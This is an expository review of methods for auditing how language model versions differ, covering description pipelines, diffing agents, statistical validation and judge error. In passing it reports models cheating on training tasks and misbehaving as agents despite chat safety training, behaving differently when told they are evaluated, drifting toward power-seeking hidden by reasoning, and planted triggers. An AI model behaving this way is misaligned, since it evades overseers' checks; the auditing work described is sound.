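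Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used this procedure on any two collections of text. They treat a description as a classifier. Let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if the description fits text x₁ better than text x₀, and 0 if it doesn't. The description's score is the average over random pairs, with x₁ from one collection and x₀ from the other:

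CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

The judge, a question-answering model, received each pair in both orders. If the judge gave the same answer both times, the pair counted as one half. With ties counted this way, the score is the description's AUC, so a useless description scores 0.5.

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3 to propose descriptions, but it could take only about 2,000 tokens, enough for five short texts from each collection. To make those ten texts informative, they trained a classifier to separate the collections and drew some of the samples from the texts it classified most confidently. They generated 60 candidate descriptions, checked each on 400 pairs and kept the best five.

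On 54 datasets that already had human-written descriptions, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 came close to the human description 7% of the time. Checking its candidate descriptions raised this to 31%, fine-tuning it as well raised it to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. These models are long obsolete, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance. But the rise from 7% to 31% came from adding the check alone, with the same model proposing descriptions.

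### Adding a goal

Two collections usually differ in several ways, and the most obvious difference may not be the one the user cares about. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore added the user's goal to the proposer's instructions in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. In one kind of test, the first collection was mostly about sports and entirely in English, while the second was mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal was to compare topics, "is in English" counted as wrong even though it was true. Including the goal made the system correct 12% more often on such tests.

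The 2023 system also asks whether a description is true of a single text, instead of comparing two. If T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of text x, then the description's validity is

V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)]

where the averages are over collections A and B. For the description "refuses to answer", V is the difference between two refusal rates, so an auditor can treat it like any other change in a rate. Zhong and colleagues set aside half of each collection so that people could check the descriptions on texts the system had not used. They gathered 675 problems for it, some of which compare the outputs of two language models.

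An auditor could use the goal to steer the proposer away from formatting and toward safety. But a narrow goal again requires the auditor to know in advance what to look for.

### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the procedure to pairs of language models. The proposer, GPT-4o, receives both models' responses to the same prompts and describes each difference as an axis, for instance from "formal" to "friendly". Two cheaper models then judge which response is further along the axis. Each judges the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts differ, the result counts as a tie.

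VibeCheck discards an axis if the two judges barely agree or if neither model consistently ranks higher on it. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the models apart from their positions on the remaining axes. It sends the pairs the classifier gets wrong back to the proposer and asks for differences not yet on the list. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds.

VibeCheck compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Its classifier was right 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three. With a fixed list of ten common axes, it was right 72% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the accuracies of ordinary text classifiers, because VibeCheck's classifier is given a response from each model and only has to decide which is which.

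The descriptions distinguished Llama 3.1 405B from GPT-4o 97% of the time on mathematics problems that both had solved. Llama used headings and over-explained its steps. Scoring only the final answers would have shown no difference on these problems.

In another test, Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's descriptions with ten differences that human annotators had found between people's answers and GPT-3.5's. VibeCheck recovered eight. The two it missed were that GPT-3.5 took questions too literally and sometimes made up facts. Both are harder to detect than differences in tone or length, because detecting them requires working out what the user meant or knowing the facts.

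### Two pipelines for closed models

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of generating descriptions with black-box access. "Model diffing" means finding out how two models differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, cites this work as its example of how to compare models whose weights are closed.

The first pipeline uses language models throughout and follows VibeCheck in outline:

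1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two responses and notes which model shows each property more strongly.
2. The software replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, turns each difference into an embedding and groups similar ones into clusters. Without the placeholder, "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" might end up in different clusters.
3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as one description.
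4. The software restores the names and assigns the description to the model named in most of the cluster's entries. It drops the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

Each model responds to each prompt only once, so many of the listed differences are sampling noise. Noise should favor each model about equally often, so the last step removes most of it from large clusters. If a cluster's entries were all independent noise, it would pass the 65% rule only 0.4% of the time with 100 entries but 34% of the time with ten, so small clusters depend on the judge's later check.

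The other pipeline comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. It passes the responses through a separate open model, the "reader", and counts which concepts appear in its activations. At each token, the reader, Llama 3.3 70B, computes a list of 8,192 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list, x, as a much longer list, a, and then reconstructs x from it:

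a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and b so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while almost all the entries of a are zero. (The function σ typically turns negative values into zeros.) Training this way tends to make each entry, called a feature, respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A language model labels each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features.

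To compare two versions, the auditor computes the share of each version's responses that activate each feature. She selects the features whose shares differ most, and a language model relabels them and turns them into descriptions. The method doesn't need the audited model's weights because the autoencoder belongs to the reader, which can process text from any source. The features therefore describe the text, not how the audited model produced it.

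Jiang and colleagues gave the language model only the responses to compare. Kempf and colleagues also included the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

The method can also describe changes in behavior when the weights stay the same. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks, with and without a system prompt stating that the model was being evaluated. The share of responses that a judge identified as showing structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher with the system prompt.

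Jiang and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders find larger differences than language models do, and that using language models alone costs two to eight times as much. Sparse autoencoders save the most when an auditor compares many models, because the auditor processes each response only once. Kempf and colleagues found the two approaches about equally good, but they had improved the language-model pipeline and used different measures of quality. They did not dispute the difference in cost.

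### Accuracy and frequency

Kempf and colleagues judge a description h on n new prompts. For prompt i, the verdict J_i is 1 if the behavior is stronger in the response from the expected model, −1 if it is stronger in the other response, and 0 if the judge sees no difference or the description doesn't apply. The judge doesn't know which model the description is supposed to fit. From its verdicts they compute

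frequency: f(h) = (number of prompts with J_i ≠ 0) / n

accuracy: acc(h) = (number with J_i = 1) / (number with J_i ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behavior distinguishes the two responses, and accuracy how often it then points to the right model. Earlier work combined the two into one number, the average of J_i, which equals f × (2 acc − 1). VibeCheck's separability score is the same average. It can hide a large difference in the evidence, as in this example from Kempf and colleagues, applied to 500 prompts:

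| Description | Prompts where it applies | Prompts where it points to the right model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare but reliable | 50 | 50 | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Common but weak | 500 | 275 | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |

A judge who guesses would get at least 275 out of 500 right about once in 70 attempts, so such a score could occur by chance in an audit that checks dozens of descriptions. Getting 50 out of 50 by guessing is practically impossible.

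### Three tests

Kempf and colleagues generated descriptions from responses to 1,000 prompts and evaluated them on another 500. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and did not target any particular behavior. In two of the three tests, the researchers compared an open model with a copy fine-tuned to behave in a known way. The third compared two releases of a commercial model. These are some of the descriptions, slightly shortened:

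| Comparison | Description | Pipeline | Accuracy | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risky advice | Fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risky advice | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter responses | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risky advice | Fine-tuned model gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident solution | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
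| Gemma 2 9B, user's gender | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter responses | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Preview uses tables to organize information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Preview uses pipe and hyphen characters for tables | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Preview uses clear headings and sections | Language model | 70.0% | 87.4% |

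The copy of Qwen was trained on examples of risky financial advice. Both pipelines found that it gave harmful advice, although few WildChat prompts ask for advice about money. The language-model description applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), and it identified the right model every time. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 80% to 100%.

Ranking the descriptions by frequency or by the combined score would have put harmful advice far below short responses, even though the change in length matters much less. Average length did fall, from 496 tokens to 68, but only the language-model pipeline reported this. The autoencoder pipeline may have missed the drop because it records whether a feature appears anywhere in a response, and length isn't a property of any one token.

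The copy of Gemma had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither pipeline found this. Both reported instead that the copy wrote shorter responses and sometimes repeated itself, which were side effects of the fine-tuning.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The copy did show the assumption when they asked what to wear to a wedding, so the fine-tuning had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They drew 200 more responses to each of these from both models, and the assumption appeared in less than 7% of responses from either, with no significant difference between them. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent, though even a perfect one would have found very little in these responses. It labeled one response containing "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another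 with nearly the same sentence.

The third test compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both pipelines found undocumented changes in style, mainly that the preview used more tables and headings. Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of the changes without a judge, by searching the responses for formatting marks. The share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

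This test is the closest to an ordinary update, and its descriptions were the least reliable. Descriptions from the language-model pipeline averaged 63% accuracy and those from the autoencoder pipeline averaged 72%, compared with at least 87% for both in the other two tests. Two releases from one developer may differ less than a model and a crudely fine-tuned copy, and the differences may depend more on the prompt.

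In all three tests, the language-model pipeline tended to describe a behavior, such as "uses tables", while the autoencoder pipeline tended to describe the characters or words that went with it, such as "pipe and hyphen characters". An auditor writing a report would usually prefer the first kind of description, but the second is more useful for confirming a finding with a text search.

Access to token probabilities did not produce deeper descriptions. Kempf and colleagues also found the tokens where the two Gemini releases' predictions differed most, sampled 20 continuations from each release at those points, and asked a language model to describe the differences. Most of the differences it described were in formatting, such as whether an equation had one dollar sign or two around it.

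### Searching for revealing prompts

A fixed prompt set can reveal only the differences that its prompts bring out. One remedy is to examine different kinds of prompts separately, so that a change confined to one topic isn't missed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) groups prompts by topic, generates one description per group from about 20 pairs of responses, and validates the descriptions statistically on held-out prompts. *PromptSplit* uses a kernel to find the categories of prompts on which two models' outputs differ most, without sampling any prompt repeatedly.

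Adaptive methods write new prompts based on what they have found so far. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025) describes an early example that compares image generators. The system finds a difference, drafts a description of the prompts that cause it, and refines the draft by generating new prompts likely to show the difference. It found, for instance, that one model put flames behind opera singers and another didn't.

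In 2026, Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* applied the idea to language models. An agent, itself a language model, can send any prompt to both models and get up to five responses from each. It reads the responses and decides what to try next, continuing for up to ten turns. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report the difference and the conditions under which it occurs. Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, starting from a different prompt each time.

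The findings were much more specific than those from fixed prompts:

- When asked for help with serious violence or weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro refused without one unless the user had mentioned self-harm.
- When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the name and the gender.
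- Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ended every response with a line break, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite didn't.

A random sample of WildChat prompts would probably contain too few requests for weapons or stories about brave bakers to reveal the first two. These examples are not typical of the agent's reports, because another model picked the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair. The researchers only spot-checked them.

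Five responses per model can easily mislead. If both models show a behavior half the time, one will show it at least four times and the other at most once on about 7% of prompts. An agent that tries ten such prompts has an even chance of seeing such a split, so it has to check any apparent difference on new prompts. When Google DeepMind gave the agent two copies of the same model, the agent reported few false differences. The researchers expect that adding a separate validation agent would reduce the number further.

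To test whether the agent could find a known change, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as to reply in French to prompts with fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that the model answered English prompts in French if they were shorter than about 175 characters, which is essentially correct. It was usually better at identifying the behavior than the condition. In one test, the instruction was to use British spelling if the prompt contained spelling errors, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained any. One run of this test reported only an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

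It also helped to have both models to compare. When the change was as subtle as making responses 10% longer, the agent almost always scored higher than a similar agent with access only to the changed model. In one test, the changed model indented Python code differently. The agent with both models found this, while the other reported that the model named all the dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby, which may have been true of the original model too.

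Google DeepMind ran the agent on the same copy of Gemma, and although it could choose its own prompts, it still missed the assumption about the user's gender. It again reported that responses were shorter and plainer. The researchers attribute the miss to fine-tuning, which had changed the copy in many other, more noticeable ways. An ordinary update can also change many things at once, so an auditor could face the same difficulty. It might help to give the agent a goal like the one in the 2023 system, such as finding differences other than length and formatting.

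The agent also needs access to both versions at the same time, because it sends each new prompt to both. This works for a developer comparing release candidates, or for an outsider if the provider keeps the old snapshot online. After a silent update replaces the old version, the auditor has only the responses she saved from it, so she can describe differences only on prompts she sent before the change.

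## How far can the generated descriptions be trusted?

A language model asked to compare two versions can report differences that arose only by chance in the responses it read. Suppose both versions include a personal anecdote in 30% of their responses, and the language model reads 20 responses from each. The number of responses with anecdotes will differ by six or more (9 and 3, for instance) about 6% of the time. With 50 unrelated traits like this one, the chance of at least one gap that large is 94%. If the language model then reported that one version uses more anecdotes, it would be describing the 40 responses correctly but would be wrong about the versions.

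The auditor should test each description on held-out prompts, which played no part in generating it, because a difference that arose by chance tends to vanish in new responses. If the auditor reused the original responses, the chance difference that led to the description would also seem to confirm it. A fixed cutoff for the size of the difference is also risky. Jiang and colleagues called a difference valid if a judge found the property in one dataset more often than in the other by over 1 percentage point. If 10% of both versions' responses have a property and the auditor checks 500 from each, chance alone produces a gap of over 1 point in the predicted direction more than a quarter of the time.

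### Testing many descriptions at once

Some false descriptions will also pass a proper test. Of 50 false descriptions tested at the 5% level, 2.5 pass on average. If the auditor's list also contains 10 true descriptions and the test has 80% power, about 8 of those pass, so roughly a quarter of her reported findings are false.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard way to limit it in 1995. With m descriptions and a limit of q:

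1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with its own threshold, (i/m) × q.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold. Report that description and every one above it in the list.

Here is the procedure for five descriptions and a limit of 5%, next to the Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.05/5 = 0.01 for all of them:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
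| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | passes | fails |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | passes | fails |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | passes | fails |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | fails | fails |

If all five descriptions were false, the fourth row's cutoff of 0.03 would let through 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 of them on average. Four descriptions pass at that cutoff, and 0.15 out of 4 is 3.75%, which is within the limit. A cutoff of 0.2 would let through one false description on average, or 20% of the five reported. A description can pass without meeting its own threshold, because the last row that meets its threshold sets the cutoff for all of them. If the smallest p-value were 0.011 instead of 0.001, all four would still pass, while Bonferroni would pass none.

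Bonferroni limits the chance of reporting even one false description, which is a stricter goal, so it has less power to detect real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones. It applies to the whole list, on average over many audits, so an auditor who picks the three most alarming descriptions out of a hundred has no guarantee that 95% of such picks are true.

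### A blinded test for each description

Pope and colleagues built this correction into their audit method. They divide the prompts into contexts, which are groups of related prompts, and reserve some prompts in each context for testing. Then, for each context:

1. GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each model and describes how they differ in at most 100 words, with instructions to focus on content more than style.
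2. A cheaper judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, gets the description and one reserved prompt with a response to it. It doesn't know which model wrote the response, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the text matches the first model.
3. After 80 to 400 such ratings, half of them for each model, the researchers compute the description's AUC. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one model's ratings tend to rank above the other's, gives the p-value.

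The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to all the descriptions from one prompt set, limits the false discovery rate to 5%. Showing GPT-5 10 or 30 responses per model instead of 20 did not consistently change how many descriptions passed.

With N ratings, the AUC of a useless description has a standard error of about 1/√(3N), or 0.05 for 120 ratings. If only one of 135 descriptions passes, its p-value must be at most 0.00037. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68 with 120 ratings and 0.60 with 400. The threshold loosens as more descriptions pass. In one comparison, 108 of 135 passed, so the weakest of them needed a p-value of at most 0.04, which an AUC of 0.59 satisfied.

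### Thirty-six planted personas

To check that the method finds real changes, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone interested in acquiring power. They ran the method four times on each of 36 personas. They looked for the persona only in descriptions from the 35 contexts on other subjects.

In one example, the persona was Hindu and the prompt asked about same-sex attraction. The ordinary model cited current scientific understanding, while the instructed model discussed the Vedas and dharma. GPT-5 described the instructed model as answering "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

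Almost every description passed, with an average AUC of 0.94. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked whether each one named the planted persona. At least one did in every run, but that is a lenient standard, because a matcher with a 5% false-positive rate would find at least one match among 35 descriptions about 83% of the time. It is better evidence that, on average, 65% of the contexts produced a description that named the persona. The share ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to, to 88% for a desire to influence the world.

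These personas could affect nearly every response. Most updates are probably less conspicuous, and three modified open models gave the method a harder test.

### Three modified models

The first was a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a process called reasoning distillation. In the second, the researchers changed ten facts stored in the weights of Llama 3 8B. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues compared each with its original on three prompt sets: statements that the model could endorse or reject (Persona), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (BOLD). The results are averages over three runs:

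| Modification | Prompt set | Descriptions tested | Passed | AUC of those that passed | Their AUC in other contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
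| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The distilled model stayed on topic more and was more likely to reject harmful ideas. The edited model had odder side effects. One of its ten edits made it answer "Tirana", the capital of Albania, when asked where Abel Seyler lived when he died. Afterwards, the model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, and turned questions into personality tests. A standard benchmark of yes-or-no answers to the Persona statements changed by only 1.5 percentage points on average. The unlearned model left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors. None of the BOLD descriptions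 mentioned Harry Potter, so the method found a side effect without being directed at it.

The number of descriptions that pass is a poor measure of how much a model changed. Many describe the same difference, and the number of ratings per description differed between experiments, with 120 for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. On the Persona prompts, the count for the edited model varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.

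Generating and testing a description cost about $0.09, so all 200 descriptions for one model cost about $18, not counting the responses. At the prices Pope and colleagues paid, most of that went to generating the descriptions with GPT-5. The 400 ratings for a description of the unlearned model cost about $0.03, so adding ratings is a cheap way to increase statistical power.

### What a passing description proves

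A description can pass the blinded test even if parts of it are false, because the test only shows that the description helps a judge tell which version wrote a response. Suppose an auditor tests "the new version is briefer, more formal and more willing to deceive", and only the length has changed. The judge can sort the responses by length alone, so the whole description passes. The false discovery limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies to descriptions that don't help tell the versions apart, and this one does.

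Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions tend to bundle several differences and that a passing description may contain inaccurate clauses. In their persona experiment, about a third of the contexts produced descriptions that passed without naming the persona. These descriptions still had an average AUC of 0.90, and most described related but vaguer traits.

This matters most for the alarming claims. According to the final summary, the edited model endorsed dominance more often and was readier to justify harm or deception. GPT-5 wrote that summary from the descriptions that passed, and nobody tested its individual themes. One of those descriptions was about escaping from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running an AI system. It had an AUC of 0.58 in its own context and 0.49 in the others, so it did not generalize. Before reporting that a model is more willing to deceive,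 an auditor should test that claim by itself on fresh prompts, and apply the correction to all the separate claims she tests.

A description can also be accurate about the collected text but misleading about the model. The researchers let the distilled model reason for up to 196 tokens and then deleted the reasoning. Some descriptions still mention visible reasoning, and one mentions the tag that marks its end. The model may have reached the token limit and continued reasoning in its answer. If so, the limit caused part of the difference, and a user who set a higher limit would see a smaller difference.

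### Comparing a model with itself

The unlearned model's result on the Persona prompts illustrates how readily a language model invents differences. GPT-5 wrote 135 descriptions in each of three runs, and none passed. Their average AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. Pope and colleagues take this as evidence that the full procedure does not "hallucinate differences".

The zero result is some evidence, but it can't replace a null test, which compares two samples from the same model so that every description that passes is a false alarm. The unlearned model really had changed, so the zero could mean either that it behaved the same on these prompts and the test correctly rejected every description, or that GPT-5 or the judge missed real differences. On the BOLD prompts, where ten descriptions passed, the researchers could not tell how many were false. Neither the main text nor the appendices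 report a null test.

Other work partly fills the gap. When Google DeepMind gave its agent two copies of the same model, the agent reported few false differences, but it chose its own prompts and had no separate validation step. Kaplan's null tests produced about as many false alarms as expected, but they used questions fixed in advance, so they don't test a procedure that generates its own claims.

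An auditor can run the missing test by sampling the old version twice and putting both samples through the whole procedure. Every description of a difference between them is then false, so the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 5% means that at most 5% of such runs should report anything. Three runs without a report are weak evidence, since a procedure that raised a false alarm in 30% of runs would still produce three clean ones about a third of the time. She needs 59 clean runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. With 50 descriptions per run at $0.09 each, that would cost about $270, plus the cost of generating the responses.

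### When the judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it rates, because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. The judge must understand the behavior well enough to rate it, and it must apply the same standard before and after a change. Kaplan notes that the judge will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

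The errors stop canceling when an update changes how often the judge makes them. Let p be the true rate of a behavior, α the share of responses without the behavior that the judge wrongly flags, and β the share with it that the judge misses. The judged rate then exceeds the true rate by

e = α(1 − p) − βp

and the measured change between versions is wrong by e_new − e_old. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives this for comparisons between prompts, and it applies equally to versions. Suppose both versions refuse 10% of requests, and the judge catches every refusal. It also mistakes 2% of the old version's helpful responses for refusals, and 8% of the new version's, because the new version opens with a caution. The judged refusal rate rises from 11.8% to 17.2%, although the true rate is still 10%.

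Crayton found an error of about this size in real data. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. The scorer seemed accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 against a second language model's labels. But when the follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, the scorer flagged 9.3 points more unsupported claims than after a neutral prompt. Using the second model's labels for the same responses, the difference was 2.3 points, which could be chance. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which was right.

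The error can reverse a result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower and the other 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. These models come from different companies, and the problem should usually be smaller for two versions of one model.

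*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting a judged rate for known error rates, which in the notation above means

corrected rate = (judged rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

The auditor has to estimate α and β from responses that people have labeled, and using one version's estimates for both can make the comparison less accurate. In Fiedler's biology test, the first judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared estimates put it 33 points behind. Labeling each model's responses separately and using a more stable method correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 points. Separate estimates also require many labeled responses. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in α, when α is around 20% to 30%, takes about 292 responses without the behavior from each version.

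In a blinded test of descriptions, using a poor judge mostly reduces statistical power, so fewer true descriptions pass. Pope and colleagues repeated their experiments with two other judges. The modifications ranked in the same order under all three, with distillation producing the most passing descriptions and unlearning the fewest. But for knowledge editing, the average number that passed fell from 29 per prompt set to 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 17 with GPT-5 nano. For unlearning, the total over all three prompt sets fell from ten to one with Gemini and two with GPT-5 nano. The side effects found in the unlearned model may be real, since the original judge was usually the best at telling models apart, but an auditor should report them as tentative.

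### Counting words and reading responses

An auditor can check some descriptions without a judge, for example by searching both sets of responses for "Albania" or "Belarus" and testing the difference like any other change in a rate. When Kempf and colleagues searched the Gemini responses for tables, they found an increase of 13.2 points, which was consistent with their judge's finding that the description applied to 11.4% of prompts. An auditor can't determine from word counts whether a response is deceptive or dangerous, and Kempf and colleagues consider manual checks essential for any description with serious implications.

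A blinded reading is a simple way to test a description. The auditor gives a reader the description and 20 held-out pairs of responses in random order, and asks which response in each pair came from the new version. A reader who guessed would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time. If the description lets a reader choose correctly 80% of the time, they have about an 80% chance of getting at least 15 right. The auditor should also ask which clause of the description the reader relied on, because a reader can use length to identify the version, just as a judge can.

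Human readers don't always agree either. In Pope and colleagues' study, two of the researchers judged whether each of 60 descriptions named the planted persona. They agreed with each other on 77% of the descriptions, and the language model agreed with one of them on 83% and with the other on 77%. Vague descriptions make such disagreements more likely, which is another reason to break them into single claims before checking them.

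## Which changes do sampled outputs miss?

The methods described so far can find a change only if it appears in the responses the auditor has collected. If a new version does something harmful once in 10,000 responses and her sample contains only 500, she will probably have no example of it. She can also miss changes because of the prompts she sends, the settings she uses or the way the provider routes her requests.

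### Behavior too rare to sample

Suppose a behavior occurs in each response independently with probability p. The chance that n responses contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor finds none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 500 sampled responses shows a behavior, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A tester needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000. A service that handles a million such requests a day would produce that behavior about 100 times daily.

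One example of a behavior doesn't show that the model has changed. If both versions show the behavior equally often, a single case found in two equally large samples is as likely to come from one version as the other. Five cases that all come from the new version are better evidence. If the new version shows the behavior in 1 of every 10,000 responses and the old version never does, the auditor needs about 67,000 responses from each version for an 80% chance of getting five.

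At that scale, the judge's mistakes outnumber the real cases. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would flag about 67 responses from the old version and 74 from the new one, a difference well within sampling noise. The auditor would have to read the flagged responses herself to find the seven real cases.

### Prompts that never bring the behavior out

Collecting 300 responses to each of 100 prompts also gives 30,000 responses, but they are not independent. If a behavior appears only on certain prompts, her chance of seeing it depends on how many different prompts she tries. If none of 100 randomly chosen prompts triggers it, up to 3% of all prompts could still do so. Kempf and colleagues' pipelines missed the assumption about the user's gender for this reason.

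Sampled outputs can easily miss a change confined to a rare topic unless the auditor asks about that topic. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a certain medicine, and the new version gives dangerous advice in 10% of its responses about it. An auditor who samples ordinary requests needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad advice at least once. If she asks only about that medicine, she needs 29, but she has to suspect the topic first. She has almost no chance of guessing a planted trigger, such as a code phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases.

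A behavioral change can also depend on the form of the request. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. Overall, 0.68% of the responses were misaligned, and the rate doubled when the prompt asked for structured data. Kaplan also cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat responses look aligned, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An auditor who sent only chat questions before and after that training could have reported that the problem was gone.

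### A change that reasoning keeps out of the answers

Some models reason before they answer, and this can hide a change even when the auditor asks the right questions. Kaplan tested the medical fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B from the drift study both with reasoning on and with it off. He also measured how far the model's activations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the shift at the 100% dose:

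| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in aligned rate on self-interest, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in aligned rate on self-interest, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
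| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At the 75% dose, an auditor testing with reasoning on could have shown that any drift in self-interest was below about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a 30-point drift, and the internal reading had made most of its shift.

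Reasoning hid most of the drift even when Kaplan capped it at 256 tokens. At the 75% dose, the drift was 5 points with the capped reasoning and 21 without reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the evidence is weaker. Reading the reasoning would not have exposed the drift, because the reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers. Fewer than 2% of responses combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

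Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the original safety training influence the answer again. Finally, reasoning raised the reference model's aligned rate from 84% to 97%, which left less room for differences to show, though this can't account for a drift of 30 points.

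The test with reasoning on was correct for that setting. But a provider can lower the reasoning effort later, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026, and the hidden drift could then appear without any new training. The auditor should therefore test every reasoning setting the endpoint offers.

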